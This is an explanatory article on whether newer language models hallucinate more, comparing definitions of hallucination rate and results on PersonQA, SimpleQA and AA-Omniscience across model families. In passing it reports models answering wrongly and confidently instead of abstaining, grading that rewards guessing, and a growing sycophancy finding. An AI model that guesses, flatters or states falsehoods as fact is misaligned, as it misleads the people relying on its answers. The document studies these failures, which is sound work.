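# Rising hallucination rates in newer language models: user satisfaction and other explanations

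## What does a hallucination rate measure?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a wrong date of birth or a reference to a court case that never took place. Developers have several ways of reducing hallucinations, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the problem persists even in state-of-the-art models.

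New models normally do better than their predecessors on most tests, but in 2025 some did worse on factual ones. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, for example, gave more false answers than the earlier o1 on PersonQA, the company's own test of facts about people. Researchers and commentators have blamed training that rewards responses users like, grading that gives credit for lucky guesses, reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning, a weaker link between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and changes in training data and model size. Others dispute that hallucination rates are rising, because rates fell on other tests and in other model families. They disagree partly because organisations use "hallucination rate" for at least three different fractions, and a new model can improve on one while getting worse on another.

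### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Adding the condition that the model presents the statement as fact excludes fiction, such as a short story about invented people. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), lecture notes from an MIT course, uses a wider definition that includes any false information a model outputs.

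These definitions compare a statement with the world. *HalluLens*, a suite of hallucination tests by Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), instead compares it with what the model had access to, meaning its training data and the text it was given. In their example, a user in late 2024 asks about the latest Summer Olympics, and a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo. The answer is wrong because it is outdated, but it agrees with the training data, so Bang and colleagues call it a failure of factuality and not a hallucination. The distinction makes sense for a developer, who can correct outdated answers by giving the model newer information but may need to get it to hold back where it would otherwise invent something. It is hard to apply from outside, because test designers can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data. Bang and colleagues have to assume that the data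 include Wikipedia. Most published rates come from comparing the model's answers with reference answers, and by that method the outdated reply counts as wrong.

Hallucinations also differ in what the model gets wrong, and each kind needs its own check. In false recall, the model states the wrong fact in answer to a closed-book question (a factual question asked without providing documents or search). OpenAI gives the example of a widely used chatbot that produced three different titles for the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, all of them wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that some researchers use the word confabulation for answers that change in this way when the question is repeated. Comparing the model's answer with a reference answer is enough to catch false recall.

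In a grounded task, such as a summary, the answer must follow from a text that the user supplies or a search tool retrieves, and an error is a claim that the text does not support. Bang and colleagues give the example of a document in which the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. When asked where the games took place according to the document, the model answers Paris. The games did take place in Paris, but the document does not support that answer, so a grader needs the document to see the mistake.

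A fabrication is a hallucination that invents something. The model may cite an article that no journal ever printed, or describe a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, one of the non-existent things that Bang and colleagues ask about to test whether a model will treat them as real. A cited source can be checked by looking for it in a catalogue. Models that can use tools may also invent actions, such as running a program, and only a log of the session can show that the action never happened. It is therefore an assumption that a rate from one kind of test applies to the others. Even within factual recall, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, leave open whether a model that does well on short answers also does well on long responses with many facts.

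### How developers train a model

The rival explanations for rising rates place the cause at different stages of training. Developers first train a base model, which learns only to predict the text in a very large collection. Kalai and colleagues argue that this stage alone pushes models towards hallucinating, even when the text contains no errors, because one-off facts follow no pattern a model could learn.

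All training after the base model is called post-training. It usually starts with fine-tuning on written conversations, which teaches the model to answer a question instead of continuing the text. Preference training comes next. People, or a second model that imitates their judgments, compare responses, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In verifiable-reward training, the model attempts problems in fields like mathematics or programming, a program checks the final answers, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to correct ones. This last stage plays a large part in producing reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Some developers reorder or interleave the later stages.

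### Three fractions with one name

When a closed-book question has a single right answer, a response is right, wrong or an abstention, which means that it gives no specific answer ("I don't know"). As shares of all the questions, the three add up:

accuracy + error share + abstention = 1

From these shares come three ways to express how often a model is wrong:

- error share = wrong answers / all questions
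- error rate per attempt = wrong answers / (right answers + wrong answers)
- error rate when not correct = wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions)

The error share is the proportion of all test questions that a model answers falsely, and OpenAI equates it with the "rate of hallucination". The error rate per attempt is the proportion of a model's answers that are false, which Bang and colleagues call the hallucination rate. The error rate when not correct covers only the questions a model failed to get right, and is the proportion of those that it answered anyway. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, calls this the hallucination rate in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which describes its test of specialist knowledge.

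The three rates can differ widely, as OpenAI's own example shows. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that Wei and colleagues built, the older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The share of all questions answered wrongly thus fell from 75% to 26%. The share of attempted answers that were wrong fell much less, from about 76% (75/99) to about 54% (26/48). Among responses that were not correct, the share that were wrong answers rather than abstentions fell from 99% (75/76) to 33% (26/78).

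All three fractions favour the newer model here, but they give different impressions of it. Its accuracy was slightly lower, so the improvement did not come from answering more questions correctly. It answered about half as many questions, and most of its answers were still wrong, which the drop from 99% to 33% can obscure.

The fractions can also move in opposite directions. In an invented example, an older model gets 40% of questions right and 30% wrong and abstains on 30%, while its successor gets 70% right and 20% wrong and abstains on 10%. The successor is wrong less often, both overall and as a share of the questions it attempts (22%, down from 43%). Yet wrong answers make up 67% of the questions it doesn't get right (20 out of 30), up from 50% for the older model (30 out of 60), so a headline based on this figure would say that hallucination had risen by a third.

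The error rate when not correct can rise even if a model gives no more wrong answers, because its denominator includes only the responses that were not correct. If a model learns the answers to questions on which it used to abstain, the number of wrong answers stays the same but the denominator shrinks, so the rate rises. Real results come close to this pattern. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on AA-Omniscience mainly through its accuracy, while hallucination rates stayed high, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A reader who has both published figures can undo the effect by multiplying the error rate when not correct by (1 − accuracy), which gives the error share, the fraction of all questions answered wrongly.

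The error rate when not correct is still worth publishing because it describes what a model does when it lacks the answer, and the questions it can answer don't affect it. Suppose a test designer removes 40 easy questions, all of which the successor in the invented pair had answered correctly. The successor now has 30 right answers, 20 wrong answers and 10 abstentions. Its error share rises from 20% to 33% and its error rate per attempt from 22% to 40%, though the model is the same. Its error rate when not correct stays at 67%. Readers would be wrong, however, to take that figure for the share of false statements in the model's output.

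In two pairs of real models, each pair tested on one set of questions, the fractions change in different directions. Wei and colleagues ran Claude 3 Sonnet and its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on SimpleQA. Bang and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, two Meta models of the same size, on PreciseWikiQA, a set of 5,000 short questions that a language model writes from Wikipedia pages. The table gives percentages for all the pairs. Where the sources do not print the figures in the last two columns or the error shares for the Llama models, the table uses values calculated from the published figures.

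| Model | Right | Wrong (error share) | Abstained | Error rate per attempt | Error rate when not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 76 | 99 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 54 | 33 |
| Invented older model | 40 | 30 | 30 | 43 | 50 |
| Invented newer model | 70 | 20 | 10 | 22 | 67 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 6 | 19 | 75 | 77 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 | 36 | 35 | 56 | 51 |
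| Llama 3.1 70B | 30 | 18 | 52 | 37 | 26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 67 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 were both more accurate than their predecessors, but they abstained far less and gave roughly twice as many wrong answers. The error rate per attempt fell for Claude and rose for Llama. Out of every hundred questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 40 more than Claude 3 Sonnet, with 23 more right and 17 more wrong. Llama 3.3 answered 32 more than its predecessor, with about 10 more right and 22 more wrong. Claude's hallucination rate therefore rose or fell depending on which fraction is used, while Llama's rose on all three.

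Single summary scores hide even more. Wei and colleagues combine accuracy with the share of attempts that were correct into an F-score, a kind of average that stays low if either part is low. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar F-scores, 38.4 and 35.0, even though GPT-4o gave wrong answers to 61% of the questions and Claude to 36%. The Omniscience Index, the main score in Jackson and colleagues' paper, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. This rewards abstaining over answering wrongly, but a model that refused every question would score 0 and would have ranked fourth of the 36 models in the paper.

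### How tests grade answers

A language model, rather than a person, usually grades the thousands of responses behind such figures by comparing each one with a reference answer. SimpleQA's grades are correct, incorrect and not attempted. Wei and colleagues illustrate them with a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect, because it contradicts the reference answer even though it is hedged. A response that tells the user to look it up counts as not attempted.

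The judges are fairly reliable on short answers. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the judge on two. Bang and colleagues put their judge's accuracy at about 96% for correctness and 97% for spotting abstentions. Faulty questions also cause errors. When a third person answered 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions, 2.8% turned out to have a real defect, such as reputable sources that disagree about a date. An error of that size doesn't matter when comparing a model that is wrong on 26% of questions with one that is wrong on 75%. It does matter for a model with 90% accuracy, because bad questions could account for as many as three of the ten responses in every hundred that were not correct.

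Small changes to the judge's instructions change how responses are graded. One SimpleQA question asks for the day, month and year in which a Carrie Underwood album was certified Gold. Under Wei and colleagues' rule, a response that gives only the correct month and year is graded as not attempted, because it is incomplete but contradicts nothing. The judge's instructions in *Cortex* (2026), which also uses SimpleQA, list incomplete answers as incorrect, so the same response would raise the error share. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tells its judge to ignore any expression of doubt and count even a random guess as an attempt. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) records a response as not attempted if the judge fails to grade it, which can only lower the measured error share.

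AA-Omniscience adds a fourth grade. If the reference answer is 24.8 and the model says 25, the answer is partially correct. The simple identity then needs another term, and the error rate when not correct becomes

wrong / (partially correct + wrong + abstained)

so that partial answers pull the rate down. The treatment of doubt differs too. Jackson and colleagues give the judge an example in which a model says that it is not aware who devised a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, and the example's grade is not attempted. SimpleQA's rule on hedged contradictions would probably make it incorrect.

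### Why rates from different tests do not line up

Test designers pick questions that are hard for models. SimpleQA includes a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models got it wrong, and most of those responses came from versions of GPT-4. Jackson and colleagues likewise used results from many developers' models to keep their questions difficult. A 75% error rate on such a test is weak evidence of how much of an ordinary conversation is false, and it can't be compared with a rate from an easier test.

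A test may change even if its name stays the same. The current version of AA-Omniscience, v1.1, has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000 in the original. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* reports that the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones and corrected others. It warns that scores are "not directly comparable with v1". Most models have a lower net score on the new version, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* attributes this to the dataset, not to any decline in the models. Someone who compared an old model's v1 score with a new model's v1.1 score could easily infer a decline that never took place.

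The judge changes as well. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview because it agreed with human graders more closely than the alternatives they tried. By August 2026 the judge was Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced that month with GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models' scores on the company's overall index changed by less than a point. Judges for two other tests changed in the same update, so these score changes do not isolate the new judge's effect on AA-Omniscience, but they show no sign of a large one.

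The wording of the request has a stronger influence. AA-Omniscience includes an instruction before each question that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. SimpleQA normally gives only the question. When Kalai and colleagues added a statement of the scoring rule to the SimpleQA questions, the order of the two OpenAI models reversed, and GPT-5-mini, their name for the newer one, became more accurate than o4-mini. Evidently, GPT-5-mini could have answered some of the questions it declined in the original test.

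Search access changes what the test measures. AA-Omniscience allows no tools, so a wrong answer reflects what the model retained from training. With a search engine, the same question tests whether the model finds the right page and reads it correctly. If an older model answered from memory and a newer one could search, a lower error share would not be evidence that the newer model had become more careful about its own knowledge.

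Many current models also run at several levels of reasoning effort, which can affect both how much a model recalls and how readily it abstains. Artificial Analysis lists each level separately. Claude Fable 5.1 currently has an accuracy of 68% at its highest setting and 67% at the one below, so the choice between those two hardly affects its accuracy. By default, Artificial Analysis also samples reasoning models with more randomness than others and lets them write up to the developer's maximum length, while models without reasoning have a fixed limit. Since 2025, the comparisons at issue have often been between an older model that answers immediately and a newer one that reasons first. A difference between them may come from the extra reasoning before the answer, the training that made that reasoning possible, or something else that changed between generations.

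## Are newer models more likely to answer wrongly when they do not know?

Between early 2025 and late 2026, the share of closed-book questions that the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered wrongly fell. For much of that time, though, the models became less likely to abstain when they did not have the right answer. OpenAI's o3 was a setback, because it gave more wrong answers than o1 on three tests. Google and OpenAI have since released models that abstain far more often when they lack the answer, but Anthropic's results show no comparable change.

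### Fewer refusals in the models before 2025

The concern predates the current reasoning models. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues examined two ways developers improve models, across several model families. Scaling up adds parameters, training data and computing power, while shaping up makes a model easier to instruct through fine-tuning, human feedback and output filters. The early models often avoided questions. The larger and more instructable ones did so less, and more often gave wrong answers that looked sensible. The models did better on questions that people found easy, but users could not rely on the answers even to those.

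The paper did not cover o1, so the researchers added a document with dozens of examples from newer models, including o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. These models also attempted tasks that were beyond them. Zhou and colleagues call the examples anecdotal, and they collected them under different conditions, running Llama with its randomness turned off and the others through their ordinary chat pages. The examples are evidence that the behaviour persisted, but we cannot use them to determine whether it had become more or less common.

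In a Universitat Politècnica de València press release about the paper, José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, says that people's sense of which tasks are hard is a poor guide to where a model will fail. A model can become less reliable in this sense even while it makes fewer errors overall. The release's headline, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, suggests a more general decline.

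### The o3 and o4-mini results

The question reached a wider public in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), which describes the models' safety tests, compares both models with o1 on PersonQA and SimpleQA. The table gives OpenAI's figures as percentages. The last column is 100 minus the sum of the other two.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Remainder |
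|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47 | 44 | 9 |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20 | 79 | 1 |

If both figures are shares of all the questions, the remainder is the share on which the model abstained, and abstention on PersonQA fell from 37% for o1 to 8% for o3. OpenAI does not define the denominators, but none of the six pairs adds up to more than 100%, which fits a shared denominator. o4-mini's SimpleQA figures are also close to the shares of all questions that OpenAI later published for the same model. OpenAI describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy "on attempted answers", which suggests that abstentions don't count, but then right and wrong answers would add up to 100% for every model, and o1's add up to only 63%. Some doubt remains because OpenAI's commentary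 refers to "claims" rather than answers. If the graders counted false claims within longer answers, the remainder would not accurately measure abstention.

On the more likely reading, o3 attempted 92 of every 100 PersonQA questions and o1 attempted 63. o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. From o1 to o3, wrong answers rose from 25% to 36% of attempts, and from 30% to 80% of the questions that the model did not get right, so the rate increased by either measure. OpenAI explains that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones, but says that finding the cause will take more research.

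Whether this made o3 the worse model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, o1 has the higher net score on PersonQA, at 31 (47 − 16) against o3's 26 (59 − 33). If a wrong answer does half as much harm, o3 leads by 42.5 to 39. The two models tie when the harm of a wrong answer is about 0.7 times the benefit of a right one (12/17). Someone looking for leads to check might prefer o3, while someone who copies answers into a document without checking them should prefer o1.

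On SimpleQA, o3 gave 2 more right answers and 7 more wrong answers per hundred questions than o1, an effect that OpenAI calls minor. But o1 had already attempted 91% of the questions, so o3 could not attempt many more. The 7-point rise in wrong answers is also not much larger than the 4-point gap between the two error rates OpenAI published for o4-mini on this test, 79% in the system card and 75% later.

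The most striking number in the card, o4-mini's 48% on PersonQA, is weak evidence of change over time, because o4-mini is a small model that OpenAI expected to know less and hallucinate more than o1. The natural comparison is with o3-mini, the previous small reasoning model. Jackson and colleagues ran both small models at high reasoning effort on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis' test of specialist knowledge. The error shares work out to 62% for o3-mini and 60% for o4-mini. For GPT-5 mini, the next small model, the figure is 41%, with accuracy almost unchanged at 24%. On SimpleQA, too, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini.

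### How the press reported a rise

Most of the coverage concentrated on PersonQA. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*, which credits TechCrunch with the first report, states that o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1, which is correct for PersonQA. Other headlines made broader claims. *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025) refers to previous models in general, but the article also gives PersonQA rates of 19% for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, and 30% for the older GPT-4o, which complicate the headline's claim.

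In order of release, OpenAI's larger models had hallucination rates of 30% (GPT-4o), 16% (o1), 19% (GPT-4.5) and 33% (o3). The rate fell by almost half, then rose to slightly above its starting level. The difference between 30% and 33% may not mean anything, because the figures come from different system cards and OpenAI cautions that results for models already in use may vary a little from those at launch. The rise from 16% to 33% is too large to dismiss for that reason, but it starts from the lowest rate in the series.

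Willison (2025), in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, a blog post from the week after the release, found the doubling interesting but doubted that it merited dozens of headlines. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of PersonQA. The passage he quotes from the card covers only PersonQA. The SimpleQA results, which show a smaller gap between o1 and o3, appear in another version of the card, so some early readers probably never saw them.

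PersonQA is an internal test, but AA-Omniscience provides an outside check. On it, Jackson and colleagues found that o1 answered 35% of the questions correctly and 45% wrongly, while o3 answered 38% correctly and 54% wrongly. Of the questions each model did not answer correctly, o1 gave a wrong answer to 69% and o3 to 87%. For every hundred questions, o3 gave about 4 more right answers and 8 more wrong ones. On all three tests, o3 attempted more questions than o1 and most of the additional answers were wrong, though the share of wrong answers doubled only on PersonQA.

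### AA-Omniscience results by model family

AA-Omniscience is also the most useful record of what happened after o3, because it covers many developers. The questions in the original version span 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. According to Jackson and colleagues, fewer than 2% of them depend on information that first became public in 2025, so newer models gain little from more recent training data. Comparisons between OpenAI models may be biased, because GPT-5 generated, filtered and revised the questions, and the researchers acknowledge that the wording might suit models related to it.

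Published results for the same model have also changed over time. GPT-5's accuracy was 39% in November 2025 and 41% in March 2026, and the result for xAI's Grok 4 changed by about the same amount. When Jackson and colleagues ran the test ten times on a sample of models, each model's scores were almost identical, so the changes are probably not due to chance. Changes in the grading, the questions or the models could explain them. A difference of two or three points between models is therefore weak evidence that one is better than the other.

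The next table gives percentages for the original version of the test only, with reasoning settings in brackets. "Neither" combines abstentions with partially correct answers. Most rows come from the March 2026 results of Jackson and colleagues, with the error share calculated from the other two figures. The rows for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 are calculated from accuracy and net score, because the error share is accuracy minus net score. The approximate values for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra assume that Astra's net score at maximum effort was about 43, its score at the next lower setting.

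| Developer | Model | Right | Error rate when not correct | Wrong (error share) | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 | 35 | 69 | 45 | 20 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 38 | 87 | 54 | 8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (high) | 41 | 82 | 49 | 11 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 (high) | 38 | 51 | 32 | 30 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 44 | 80 | 45 | 11 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex (xhigh) | 52 | 87 | 42 | 6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57 | 86 | 37 | 6 |
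| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | about 58 | 92 | about 38 | about 3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (max) | about 62 | 51 | about 19 | about 19 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 | 87 | 53 | 8 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 56 | 91 | 40 | 4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 50 | 22 | 22 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 36 | 48 | 31 | 33 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 (reasoning) | 46 | 60 | 32 | 22 |
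| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 46 | 61 | 33 | 21 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67 | about 73 | 24 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | R1 (reasoning) | 31 | 90 | 62 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 (reasoning) | 29 | 80 | 57 | 14 |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 (reasoning) | 33 | 82 | 54 | 12 |
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 (no reasoning) | 25 | 89 | 67 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | V3, March 2025 (no reasoning) | 22 | 77 | 60 | 18 |
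| DeepSeek | V3.2 (no reasoning) | 24 | 93 | 71 | 5 |

From the first row to the last, the error share fell for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and for DeepSeek's reasoning models, and rose only for DeepSeek's models without reasoning. The results for the error rate when not correct were less favourable. It rose for Anthropic and for DeepSeek's models without reasoning, and fell for Google and for DeepSeek's reasoning models. For OpenAI, it rose from 69% to 92% and then fell to 51%.

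**OpenAI.** In April 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20 for GPT-5.5, which means it answered 37% of the questions wrongly, down from 49% for GPT-5. As a share of attempts, wrong answers fell from 55% to 39%. GPT-5.5 knew more than GPT-5, but it was no better at recognising when to decline to answer. When it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 86% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5 (82%).

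The rate of wrong answers did not change steadily between these two models. GPT-5.1 was slightly less accurate than GPT-5 but answered far fewer questions wrongly, 32% compared with 49%, because it abstained more. GPT-5.2 then lost most of this improvement. Some of the difference comes from the reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 answered 38% of the questions wrongly at medium effort and 45% at its highest setting. Of the questions it did not get right, it answered 61% wrongly at medium effort and 80% at the highest. This 19-point gap between settings is larger than many of the gaps between model generations.

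GPT-6 Astra brought a much larger change in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured its error rate when not correct at 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with both at maximum effort. Astra's accuracy was also 4 points higher. There were fewer questions that Astra didn't get right, and it gave wrong answers to a much smaller proportion of them, so its error share must have fallen by more than two-fifths.

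**Google.** When Gemini 3 Pro launched, The Decoder reported that it had a net score of 13 and an accuracy 14 points above that of Grok 4, the previous leader. Gemini 3 Pro answered far more questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and fewer wrongly. But among the questions it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 91% instead of abstaining, up from 87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed this. Its accuracy was less than a point below that of Gemini 3 Pro, but its wrong answers fell from 40% to 22% of all questions, while abstentions and partial answers rose from 4% to 22%. This is nearly the opposite of the change from o1 to o3. Gemini 3 Pro could evidently have avoided many of its wrong answers without losing many right ones. The results don't show how Google achieved this.

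**Anthropic.** Claude Opus 4.1 led the first ranking in November 2025 because it abstained more than its rivals. Jackson and colleagues put its error rate when not correct at 48%, compared with 81% for GPT-5. (Their March 2026 highlights list 0% for Opus 4.1, but the underlying data have no entry for it, so the zero is probably a missing value.) The rate then rose to 60% for Opus 4.5 and 61% for Opus 4.6, although the share of all questions that the models answered wrongly hardly changed, from 31% to 33%.

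Most of the increase comes from the denominator, the share of questions the model didn't get right, which fell from 64% for Opus 4.1 to 54% for Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 had given as many wrong answers as Opus 4.1, its rate would still have been 58%. Additional wrong answers account for only 3 of the 13 points, and a difference that small could be drift. The newer model mainly learned the answers to questions on which the older one would have abstained.

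Opus 4.7 had a net score of 26 in April 2026, up from 14 for Opus 4.6. Its accuracy was at most 56%, so it answered no more than about 30% of the questions wrongly. In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues reported an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43 for Claude Fable 5.1, which is from a separate line of Anthropic models. It answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, fewer than any Opus model in the table, but its error rate when not correct is the highest of the four Anthropic models there. Its entry is labelled "Default Fallback", which suggests that another model may have answered some of the questions.

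Wrong answers rose more clearly between two of Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models. With reasoning on, Claude 4 Sonnet answered 22% of the questions correctly and 22% wrongly, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 32% correctly and 32% wrongly. Half of each model's attempts were wrong, but the newer model attempted more questions, so it gave ten more wrong answers per hundred questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answered 40% correctly and 28% wrongly.

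**DeepSeek.** DeepSeek's V3.2 hallucinated less than R1 when it reasoned before answering, but more than the March 2025 release of V3 when it did not. With reasoning on, the error share fell from 62% for R1, released in January 2025, to 54% for V3.2. With reasoning off, it fell from 67% for the first release of V3 to 60% for the March 2025 release, then rose to 71% for V3.2. The error rate when not correct rose and fell in the same pattern, and accuracy without reasoning barely changed.

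**Other developers.** In the March 2026 data, the share of questions answered wrongly rose in some newer models from other developers and fell in others. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B answered 60% of the questions wrongly and its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, 70%, which is consistent with the rise that Bang and colleagues found on their Wikipedia questions. On AA-Omniscience, however, Llama 3.3 was also slightly less accurate. xAI's share of wrong answers fell from 61% for Grok 3 to 38% for Grok 4. The Chinese developer MiniMax's share fell from 69% for M2 to 53% for M2.1, then rose to 66% for M2.5.

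The largest drop was at Z AI, another Chinese company. With reasoning on, GLM-4.6 gave a wrong answer rather than abstaining on 95% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, and GLM-5 did so on 34%. Both models were about 27% accurate, so the improvement came almost entirely from abstaining more often. Rates have changed this much in both directions, sometimes within a year and at the same company, so the evidence doesn't support a general rise or a steady decline in hallucination among newer models.

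### The latest results and the two figures for Gemini 4 Carbon

Version 1.1 of the test came out in October 2026 with a different set of questions, so its results are in a separate table below, as of early November. Where Artificial Analysis did not list all three figures in its highlights, the missing values are calculated from the others. The limits for Claude Opus 5.5 are based on its net score of 48 and the third-highest accuracy of any model, which was 66%.

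| Model | Right | Error rate when not correct | Wrong (error share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68 | about 69 | about 22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | at most 66 | at most 57 | at most 19 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | about 59 | 11 | about 5 |

Opus 5.5 answered fewer questions wrongly than Fable 5.1, but it cannot be compared directly with Opus 4.6 because the test version changed. Gemini 4 Carbon did better still, giving a wrong answer to only 11% of the questions it did not get right, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original test. The new selection of questions could explain part of this drop, but probably not most of it, because Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy changed by only one point between the two versions and its net score by only three.

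A low rate alone does not make a model useful, since a model could reach 0% by never answering. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the original test, at 1%. Gemini 4 Carbon, by contrast, also had the highest net score in version 1.1. It answered well over half the questions correctly and abstained on most of the rest.

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives a much lower figure for the same model on the same test, possibly because it counts wrong answers as a share of all questions rather than only those not answered correctly. A net score of 54 and an error rate when not correct of 11% imply that Carbon answered between 4.3% and 4.8% of all questions wrongly, allowing for rounding. The 4.2% is just below this range, but Voss dates it to 7 November, so a small update in the first week of the month could explain the difference.

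The 4.2% may instead belong to a different model. In version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest error rate when not correct, which Artificial Analysis rounds to 4%. Voss describes the 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, which would fit Argon if it reached 45%. Artificial Analysis also publishes the error rate when not correct, but not the error share. A mix-up between two Gemini 4 models therefore seems slightly more likely than a change of denominator, but the published figures are not enough to be sure.

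Voss does confuse the denominators elsewhere in the article, saying that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions in AA-Omniscience. In the April 2026 results of Jackson and colleagues, 22% is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that a model listed as Grok 4.20 did not answer correctly, so its share among all questions must have been lower. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the figure comparable with other published AA-Omniscience hallucination rates is 11%, while its share of wrong answers among all questions is between 4% and 5%.

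## Do newer models invent more when they cite, summarise or act?

AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA test what a model can recall in a short answer, but people also ask models to find sources, summarise documents and write programs. Newer models invent less than older ones on most of these tasks, and the improvement is largest for references. Some newer models did worse at summarising in 2025, and there is too little evidence on invented actions to establish a trend.

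### Invented references

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write short literature reviews, then searched for every work the models cited. According to IntuitionLabs (2026), 55% of GPT-3.5's citations were fake, compared with 18% of GPT-4's.

Queen and Zou (2026, *The shelf life of LLM findings*) gave newer models the same task. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated citations, though some other models still did. The test was part of a larger study in which Queen and Zou, at Stanford University, repeated 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they measured the effect in every model and fitted a trend line by release date. They call a finding expired if the line's value at the end of September 2026 is a fifth or less of the original effect. Of the 50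 findings, 22 had expired by this rule, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had become stronger.

Fake citations are among the expired findings. Hallucinations on niche subjects and invented names of software packages have only weakened, so newer models still produce them. One of the three effects that grew is praise that follows a user's preference, which bears on the theory that training for user satisfaction raises hallucination rates. But not every form of sycophancy has grown. Six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception expired, and newer models are much less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it.

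The study appeared on a website and has not been peer reviewed, as UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* points out, citing *Nature*. "Expired" is also a fairly loose label. If the effect is the share of fake citations, the threshold is a fifth of 55%, or 11%, so the finding would count as expired even if the trend line still stood at one fake citation in ten. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about the study, Turner (2026) interprets its citation results as showing that the best current models' rate of fake citations is at or close to zero. The trend line covers large and small models together, so it depends partly on which models the researchers chose for each period. Because Walters and Wilder's results have been public since 2023, developers have also had three years to work on this failure.

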